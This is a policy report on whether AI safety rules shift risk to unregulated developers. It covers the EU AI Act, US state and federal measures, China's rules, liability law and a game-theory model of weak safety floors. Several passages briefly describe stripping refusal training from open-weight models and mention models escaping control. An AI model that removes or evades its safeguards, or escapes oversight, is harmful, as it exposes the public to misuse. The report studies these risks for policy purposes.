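# Does regulating some AI developers shift risk to those the rules do not reach?

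## What does it mean for a safety rule to shift risk to someone else?

Most AI products pass through several companies before anyone uses them. One company trains a large general-purpose model, others adapt it to particular jobs, and others store it or rent out the computers that run it. Governments have begun to write safety rules for this industry, so far mainly for the companies that train the models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires those companies to document their models, and to test and secure any that are classed as posing systemic risk. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to people who modify someone else's model, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

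A rule that binds part of an industry can change what the rest of it does. The standard example comes from climate policy. If one country makes its steelmakers pay for their carbon emissions, some production may move to a country that does not, and emissions there go up. The worry is that AI rules could similarly make one group of companies safer while the danger grows among companies and individuals the rules do not reach. Whether that happens depends partly on the facts and partly on what "shifting risk" means, because people use the phrase in several ways.

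### One model on its way to a user

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model with close to three trillion parameters (Chen, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, 2026). The parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Moonshot is the upstream developer, meaning the company that trained the original general-purpose model.

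The chain may start further back. US officials and the American developer Anthropic accuse Moonshot of distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Moonshot denies this (Liu, 2026, *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*).

For its first days on the market, Kimi K3 worked like a closed model. Moonshot kept the weights, and customers sent their requests to Moonshot's service. On 27 July the company published the weights, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That made Kimi K3 an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. An open-weight model isn't necessarily open-source, since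 its developer can keep the code and training data private. The licence requires businesses that sell access to language models and earn more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of its control over the model. A company that runs its own closed model can watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), copies of open weights spread quickly and irreversibly, and generally nobody can monitor their use centrally. The licence gives Moonshot a legal claim on large hosts, but Moonshot still cannot change or withdraw a copy on somebody else's machine.

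Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, was one of the companies that took a copy. It is a downstream developer, meaning one that modifies another developer's model. Its product, Tenet, is Kimi K3 with further training on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, according to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*. In each task, the model received a folder of documents and a short request like one a law partner might write, then produced a piece of legal work. A second model graded the work against an expert's checklist, and the training strengthened behaviour that scored well. The job took about 150 Nvidia chips and two months. Fireworks AI, Harvey's partner in the work, reports that Tenet then completed 19.7% of the tasks in a legal test, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3.

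Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically costs less than 1% of what the original training did, according to Williams and colleagues, who draw on earlier research. One exception is a model that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) came from that base. The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) that Cursor had not told its users where the base came from.

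Fireworks is a host. Hosts store models for download, rent out the computers that run them, or run them for customers, and one host can offer its service through another. Customers of Microsoft's cloud can use Kimi K3 through Fireworks, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). So a business may deal with Microsoft while Fireworks runs a model that Moonshot trained. The last party in the chain is the user, who in Tenet's case is a lawyer, though Harvey still presents Tenet as a research preview.

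Each of these companies could add safeguards, or measures that make a model less likely to cause harm. Moonshot can train the model to refuse certain requests, Fireworks can filter what passes through its servers, and Harvey can choose who gets an account. So when a rule applies to one company, the others can change their own safeguards in response.

### Harm, work and legal responsibility

In the simplest sense, a safety rule shifts risk when it causes harm to come through a different actor. Suppose a law requires developers of closed models to make them refuse to help break into computer networks. After a closed model refuses to help, a would-be intruder downloads an open-weight model whose refusal training someone has removed. The intrusion still happens, but through people the law does not bind. This is displacement, an increase in risk from less regulated actors caused by a rule on other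 actors.

A safety rule can also shift the work of making a product safe to someone else. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it for sale. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialist, the generalist can spend less on safety because the specialist must bring the product up to the standard anyway. In many of the cases modelled, the rule backfires, meaning that the finished product is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

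Transferring safety work need not be bad, though. Harvey presumably knows better than Moonshot what can go wrong in a contract review, and Williams and colleagues note that upstream developers often lack such sector knowledge. They also note that a downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to find its faults.

Legal responsibility can move from one company to another without any change to the product. European guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change is large, and they suggest a marker of roughly a third of the computation used to train the original. This is a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the amount of training computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, The Next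 Web judged that Harvey's model, Tenet, almost certainly falls well below the threshold, so most of the duties stay with Moonshot, which developed the original model. That is a news outlet's reading, and no regulator has ruled on it. If it is right, Harvey has changed the model's behaviour considerably but taken on few of a model provider's duties. The EU could give Harvey those duties by lowering the threshold, without any change to Tenet.

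Only the movement of harm is displacement. The other two matter because they can cause it. If a company no longer has a duty, it may stop doing the work, and the danger may then grow, unless someone else does the work as well or better. Anyone who argues that a rule "shifts risk" because it shifts liability still has to show that harm moves too.

### The displacement rate

Displacement is easy to confuse with a gap, which is danger that a rule never reached. If people strip safeguards from open-weight models at the same pace before and after a law on closed models takes effect, the law has not displaced that risk, though it may be too narrow.

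The displacement rate keeps the two apart. It is the increase in expected harm from less regulated actors that a rule causes, divided by the decrease the rule achieves among regulated ones. (Expected harm is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up.) Take a rule with these effects, in arbitrary units:

| | Without the rule | With the rule | Change caused by the rule |
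|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Unregulated firms | 30 | 48 | +18 |
| Total | 130 | 88 | −42 |

The displacement rate is 18/60, or 30%. The net gain is 42, or 60 × (1 − 0.30). The original 30 units from unregulated firms are a gap and are not included in the calculation.

At a rate of 100%, the rule leaves total harm unchanged, and above 100% it increases total harm. If harm from unregulated firms had risen to 100 instead of 48, the rate would have been 70/60, about 117%, and total harm would have risen from 130 to 140. The rate can be negative if safety methods that regulated firms develop spread to firms outside the rule.

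The heading "without the rule" refers to what would have happened otherwise, which can differ from what happened before. Suppose harm from unregulated firms would have climbed from 30 to 40 anyway because open-weight models were improving. Then the rule caused only 8 of the 18 extra units, and the rate drops to about 13%. In a field that changes this fast, a simple before-and-after comparison will tend to count growth that was coming regardless as an effect of the rule.

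The rate also doesn't measure how much a rule achieves. A weak rule that cuts harm by 2 and displaces none of it has a perfect rate of 0%, but the rule in the table does 21 times as much good.

This measure is also awkward when regulated and unregulated companies make a product together. If a rule binds only Harvey, and Moonshot responds by cutting back its safety training, any resulting harm reaches the lawyer through Harvey and could be attributed to either company. For a joint product, it is simpler to compare the safety of the finished product with and without the rule. The term "backfiring" is based on this comparison.

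### A measure borrowed from climate policy

The displacement rate is adapted from carbon leakage. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. The modelled rates that the IPCC surveyed ranged from about 5% to 130%. The 2007 definition implies but does not state that the action causes the increase elsewhere. A later IPCC definition, which the biodiversity panel IPBES reproduces in its glossary entry *leakage effect*, makes this explicit by measuring against a baseline and counting increases through "induced changes" in such things as prices and production.

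That later definition covers leakage between sectors as well as between countries. This matters for AI because Harvey and a closed-model developer may well operate under the same government. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) gives a modelled example, in which capping only firms' emissions leaves households in the same economy burning more fossil fuel than they would under a cap on everyone. But the comparison is with a wider cap. If it were with no cap at all, some of what the paper calls leakage might count as a gap.

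Nobody appears to have measured a displacement rate for AI. Carbon dioxide is easier to study because a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and statisticians can estimate the tonnes from fuel use. Harms from AI range from fake intimate images to help with biological weapons, and the gravest are possibilities that analysts have to estimate with few past cases. Evidence is thin even for ordinary harms. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a particular modification was the cause.

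Gomes (2026) comes nearest in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restricting access to open-weight models may displace risk into places with less oversight. The evidence consists of indicators, including a US case over the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. These show people getting round restrictions, but the restrictions were export controls and employers' bans. Neither figure measures how much harm followed or how much the restriction prevented.

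Marginal risk is a related quantity that has had more attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term to mean the extent to which a model's release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This matters for displacement because a user who switches from a regulated model to an unregulated one adds little to the harm if the unregulated model offers little that was not already available.

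### How displacement could happen

There are four main routes, and a single rule could open more than one of them.

- Someone else in the chain may reduce their safety effort. The generalist who leaves the work to a regulated specialist is one case. Laufer and colleagues also raise the reverse, that rules on the generalist alone risk giving specialists a "free pass" to profit from dangerous uses. In their own numerical example, though, regulating the generalist alone made the products of all three specialists slightly safer.

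- People may remove safeguards. Thousands of open-weight text models already exist that someone has fine-tuned for this purpose, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. This becomes displacement only if a rule makes the practice more common or more harmful, for instance because stricter refusals in the standard versions increase demand for stripped ones. Size is some obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the largest open-weight models take enough resources and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

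- Developers may change how or where they release models. If the law is lighter on open weights, a company near the line may publish; if it is heavier, the company may keep its weights private or launch in another country. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a choice of this kind, and in its model the effect of a rule depends on the penalty, on where the threshold sits and on how capable the model was to begin with.

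- Users may switch to models outside the rule, because regulated ones refuse them, cost more or arrive later. The motive has to be traced back to the rule before the switch counts. Harvey used to send its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and has now built one on Chinese open weights, which from a distance looks like flight from regulation. The reasons The Next Web gives are the bills from those suppliers and the quality of the legal work.

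## Who is bound by current AI safety rules, and who escapes them?

All four routes depend on a rule covering some companies and not others, and governments decide who is covered in different ways. The EU and three American states look mainly at how much computation a developer used for training, while China looks at whether a company offers a service to the public. The White House, in a voluntary testing programme it completed in August 2026, reportedly looked at whether the developer publishes the weights. So a developer can face heavy duties for a model in one place and none for the same model in another, and a company that modifies or hosts the model usually has much lighter duties than the company that trained it.

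### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market under its own name is the model's "provider", wherever the company is based. Most of the duties concerning models fall on the provider. The European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the duties and will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

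As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for regulators;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
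- appoint a representative in the EU if it has no establishment there.

These duties concern information and copyright. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for danger and act on what they find. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find its failures), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to contain. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they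 comply.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. A provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them.

EU legislators created the exemption to support research and innovation, and because they considered that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is for. This reasoning helps explain why the exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. Publishing the weights may well substitute for a document describing the model, but it doesn't test the model or make it less dangerous. An open-weight publisher of a systemic-risk model therefore has the same obligations as a closed developer,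 including documentation.

The duties are the same on paper but harder to carry out with open weights. The Commission expects systemic-risk providers to assess and reduce risk continuously while the model is in use. An open-weight publisher can't do that for copies it no longer controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the Code of Practice acknowledges this problem. The Code encourages publishers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning downstream companies.

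Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission says a licence is disqualified if, for example, it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires a further licence above some number of users. A developer can still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, or verify who downloads the model, without losing the exemption. Moonshot requires large sellers of Kimi K3 to reach a separate agreement with it, which looks like a disqualifying term. If it is, Moonshot must provide the full documentation however much computation the model took.

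Model repositories almost entirely escape current AI safety rules. When a developer uploads a model to a site someone else runs, the developer is the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties by storing Kimi K3.

The guidelines also let an upstream developer pass on its duties. For example, an American developer might supply a model to an American software company and clearly exclude the EU from the model's distribution and use. If the software company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the product. The duties then fall on a company that didn't train the model and may know little about how it was made.

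### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when a modified model counts as a new one, so whether Harvey owes a provider's duties for Tenet depends on guidance from the European Commission. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training computation as an indication that a modifier has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

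If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it isn't.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a fine-tuner who trains it on 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The whole job comes to:

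6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly 800,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning job. The fine-tuner would need almost 8 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The job also falls short of the lower fallback threshold, for a model without systemic risk, by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Commercial projects can come much closer to the threshold. If each of the 150 or so chips that Harvey used sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second for two months, Harvey used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a quarter of the higher fallback. This estimate is crude, and the comparison assumes that Kimi K3, given its size, is a systemic-risk model. Harvey would be well over the lower fallback.

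Cursor seems to exceed the Commission's marker. If the quarter of pretraining attributed to Kimi K2.5 is a share of computation, Cursor added about three times as much computation as the original model used, or about nine times the marker.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Act presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier takes on the duties to notify, test and reduce risk.

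A developer whose modification falls below the one-third threshold generally has no duties as a model provider, though it may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. The threshold is open to some argument because the guidelines describe it as indicative, which would let the European Commission pursue a small modification with large effects. The Commission's FAQ, however, presents the figure as the test and says that most fine-tuning will not meet it.

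The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning job takes more computation on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk. That seems to leave the original provider to anticipate smaller modifications. A closed developer has some chance of doing so because customers fine-tune its model through its own service, but the publisher of an open-weight model may never learn that a modification exists. The Commission also treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification.

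### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, using nearly identical definitions. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its heaviest duties do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of such models will operate in those states.

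A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is whoever trained such a model. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, and the other two states allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

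A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

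Illinois goes further than the others. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that they comply.

None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. They require a large developer to write down its own standards and follow them, so a developer with an undemanding framework can comply at fairly low cost. A rule that changes little for the developers it covers gives few people a reason to move outside its reach, so it should cause little displacement.

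Fine-tuners fall outside the rules unless they use enormous amounts of computation. The 10²⁶ threshold includes a developer's own later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting training into stages. But in California and New York, a person is a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model. Illinois' shorter wording suggests the same. The fine-tuner with 10 million tokens would use about one 24-millionth of the threshold, even if the base model is well above it.

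The laws also do not exempt open weights. They define deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same disclosures as launching a chatbot. But some provisions are poorly suited to open weights. A large developer's framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights, which no longer matters once it has released them. If someone modifies the weights and this leads to death or injury, it counts as a critical safety incident only if the modification was unauthorised, and an open licence normally authorises it. Mass harm from a modified model can still count under another part of the definition.

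When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act bill in December 2025, her approval statement noted that a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified may describe the limits of its knowledge (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This implies that the upstream developer may still have something to report after it no longer controls the model.

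The definition of catastrophic risk also includes a version of marginal risk. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook that already contains the dangerous information but not to a rival's open-weight model.

The revenue threshold exempts some companies that train very large models from the heavier duties. Moonshot would owe those duties only if it trained a model of its own using more than 10²⁶ operations and its revenue passed $500 million. Frontier developers with less revenue still have to make the basic disclosures, but the penalties in New York's act apply only to large developers. Those penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

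California's lawmakers knew that SB 53 left a gap. They wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

Companies that host other developers' models have no duties for those models in California or, under the Senate's version, in Illinois. New York's wording is a little loose. Only a large frontier developer has to file a disclosure statement and pay toward the cost of supervision, but the penalty for not filing applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", which the act never defines. That clause could be read to cover a cloud company running someone else's model, but the more natural reading is that the company has no duties.

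### The federal testing framework

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, mainly so officials could examine the models' cybersecurity risks. The administration finished the framework for these previews in August, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

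On 4 August, officials told AI companies at a closed White House meeting that the US review of frontier models would not cover open-weight models. Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed people in a story that The Straits Times carried as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Three people familiar with the policy gave the same account in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models were exempt too, so the exemption depended on how a model was released, not on the developer's nationality.

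The August exemption may not have lasted. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. No published text shows whether it did, and a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret. The exemption is therefore best treated as a reported position whose current status is unconfirmed.

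Even at its clearest, this exemption differed from the EU's because the review was voluntary for every company. In practice, the exemption meant that the government asked closed developers to show their models before release but did not ask open-weight publishers.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as unintended hacking, to set up an internal team to check those controls, and to accept outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to create the team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards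 for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, which do not include Moonshot, Harvey or Fireworks.

### China's rules on public services

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to open and closed models alike, as Özcan and colleagues note. But they cover only companies that use generative AI to offer text, images or other content as a service to the public in mainland China, whether through their own app or through an interface that other programs use. These companies are responsible for what the service produces and must obtain their training data lawfully. If the service could shape public opinion, they must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the regulator. An organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China is outside the Measures.

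This is nearly the reverse of the European approach. A Chinese company that downloads Kimi K3 and launches a public chatbot must meet the duties itself, even though it did not train the model. Moonshot must meet them for its own chatbot. The Measures appear to impose no duties on Moonshot for copies of the weights that people use abroad, or on Harvey and Fireworks when they serve American customers.

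The duties also differ in content. Özcan and colleagues describe rules that focus more on permitted content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A company can comply with them without checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

### Liability and licences

A company that no safety rule covers may still have to pay for harm it causes. In Europe, the main change is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is less clear whether a file containing only a model's weights counts as software, and courts may have to decide.

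The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a model and a company builds it into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, can be liable for a defect in the model. A business that publishes weights commercially can't count on this protection. Charging for software is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi K3 and wants separate agreements with large hosts, would have trouble presenting its release as non-commercial.

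Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, or change or increase an existing one.

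The liability directive's test does not depend on the amount of computation used. Someone who spends 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP removing a model's refusals falls far below the Commission's one-third marker for becoming a provider, but could be a manufacturer under the directive if they sell the result. The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. That could be hard to establish for a neural network, because fine-tuning may alter billions of weights.

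The directive has other limits. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A law firm that loses a case because Tenet misread a contract can't claim. The directive also isn't much help against an anonymous modifier with no money. Hosts can be liable if they import a product into the EU. They can also be liable as distributors, as a last resort, if they name neither a European company responsible for the product nor their own supplier.

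American law leaves more of this to ordinary lawsuits. New York's act gives injured people no new right to sue, and it expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm, so the developer could blame, for example, whoever fine-tuned its model.

Licences also shift responsibility from developers to the people who use their models. Many developers publish their weights under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which supply the material "as is" and disclaim liability for the results of its use. Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibits a list of uses and requires users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over what they did with the model.

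Terms like these divide liability between the developer and the people who accept the licence. They don't bind a person the model injures, and the liability directive forbids companies to exclude their liability to that person by contract. They are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A downstream developer with a business to protect will probably take the terms seriously, but the people most likely to cause deliberate harm have the least reason to do so.

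### Duties by actor and regime

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. "None" means the regime imposes no duty for acting in that role. A cloud company that also trains frontier models has an upstream developer's duties for those models.

| Regime | Upstream developer (closed model) | Open-weight publisher | Downstream developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding: documentation and copyright duties; safety duties for systemic-risk models. Voluntary: Code of Practice | Binding: the same, but without documentation if the licence qualifies and the model has no systemic risk. Voluntary: Code of Practice | Binding if it significantly changes the model (marker: a third of original compute) | None |
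| EU Product Liability Directive (products from 9 December 2026) | Binding: liability for defects | Binding if the release is commercial | Binding after a substantial modification | Binding only as importer or distributor of last resort |
| California SB 53 | Binding above 10²⁶ operations; framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Binding: the same | None, unless its own training passes 10²⁶ | None |
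| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Binding: as in California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | Binding: the same | None, unless its own training passes 10²⁶ | Probably none |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Binding: similar to New York; framework and annual audit from 2028 | Binding: the same | None, unless its own training passes 10²⁶ | None |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary | Reported exempt in early August 2026; unconfirmed since | No reported duty | No reported duty |
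| White House accord | Voluntary: six signatories | Voluntary: signatories only | Voluntary: signatories only | Voluntary: signatories only |
| China's Interim Measures | Binding if it offers a public service in mainland China | Binding if it offers such a service | Binding if it offers such a service | Binding if it offers such a service itself |

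## What do economic models predict when only part of the chain is regulated?

Several researchers have used game theory to study what happens when safety rules apply to only part of the chain, as most current rules do. A game here consists of the players, the choices open to each, and what each earns from every combination of choices. Solving the game means finding choices that no player would want to change, given what the others do.

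These games are much simpler than the AI industry. Their numbers have no units, and nobody appears to have fitted the games to data from real AI companies. They are useful because the reader can see which assumption produces displacement and which one prevents it.

### A generalist and a specialist

The game that Laufer and colleagues built has a regulator, a generalist and a specialist. The last two might be Moonshot and Harvey. In the simplest version, an AI model has only one property, its safety, which is a number that starts at zero. Play goes in four steps:

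1. The regulator announces a floor for each company, meaning the lowest level of safety at which it may pass the model on. The generalist's floor is θG and the specialist's is θD. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The generalist gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings its safety up to β₀.
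4. The specialist adapts the model and brings its safety up to β₁, which can't be lower than β₀.

Either company can walk away when its turn comes. There is then no product, and both earn nothing.

Revenue is r × β₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. Costs rise with the square of the safety each company adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones get steadily more expensive. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. What the two companies earn is therefore:

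UG = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀² (generalist)

UD = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)² (specialist)

We can solve this game by starting with the specialist, which moves last. With no floor, it adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its share of the extra revenue. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, whatever level it started from. The generalist can predict this, and by the same reasoning it stops at δr/2c₀.

Now let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and let the companies split revenue equally. Putting these values into the paper's formulas gives the following results:

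| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Generalist invests | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
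| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why a weak floor backfires

A safety floor of 0.49 on the specialist weakens the generalist's incentive to do safety work, even though the product would have reached 0.50 without the rule. Before the rule, any safety work the generalist skipped was missing from the finished product, and the generalist lost revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to make up the shortfall.

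So the generalist invests nothing in safety. Its half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend. The specialist now has to do all the safety work, which costs it 0.49², or about 0.240. That leaves it a profit of about 0.005, so it stays in the market.

A lower floor makes investing nothing less profitable for the generalist, because a less safe product brings in less revenue. A generalist that invests nothing earns half the floor, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by carrying on as before only when the floor is above 0.375. The rule therefore backfires when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. The harm is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses about a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the generalist doesn't change its behavior and the rule has no effect.

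A strict floor on the specialist does make the product safer, and a floor of 1.00 doubles its safety. The generalist then has to do some of the work itself, because the specialist would otherwise withdraw. But the specialist makes no profit, and with a floor above 2 the companies can't cover their costs, so there is no product.

Laufer and colleagues prove a more general result. Write β₁ᴬ for the safety the product reaches with no regulation. Then for any split with 0 < δ < 1, there is some floor θD on the specialist, with 0 < θD < β₁ᴬ, for which:

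β₁(θD) < β₁ᴬ

Whenever the companies share the revenue and costs have this squared form, some floor set below the unregulated level of safety makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. This happens because, as in the example, a floor just below β₁ᴬ costs the generalist a little revenue and saves it a sizeable part of its safety spending. A floor at or above β₁ᴬ can't backfire, because the finished product has to meet it.

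The theorem shows that there is always a floor that backfires, but not that regulators are likely to choose one. The range of floors that backfire depends on the revenue split. In the example, it starts at about 0.30 if the generalist takes 80% of the revenue, and at 0.45 if it takes 20%. The theorem does not cover a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from products built on them. In this game, such a developer would invest nothing in safety with or without the rule, so the rule cannot reduce its investment.

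The rule can also reduce safety only slightly while greatly reducing one company's profit. In the paper's worked example, once the companies know about the 0.49 floor, they choose a new split that maximizes their combined profit. The generalist's share rises to about 88%. It invests 0.245, almost as much as before, and the specialist earns nothing. Safety still ends at 0.49, so the rule mainly moves profit from the specialist to the generalist.

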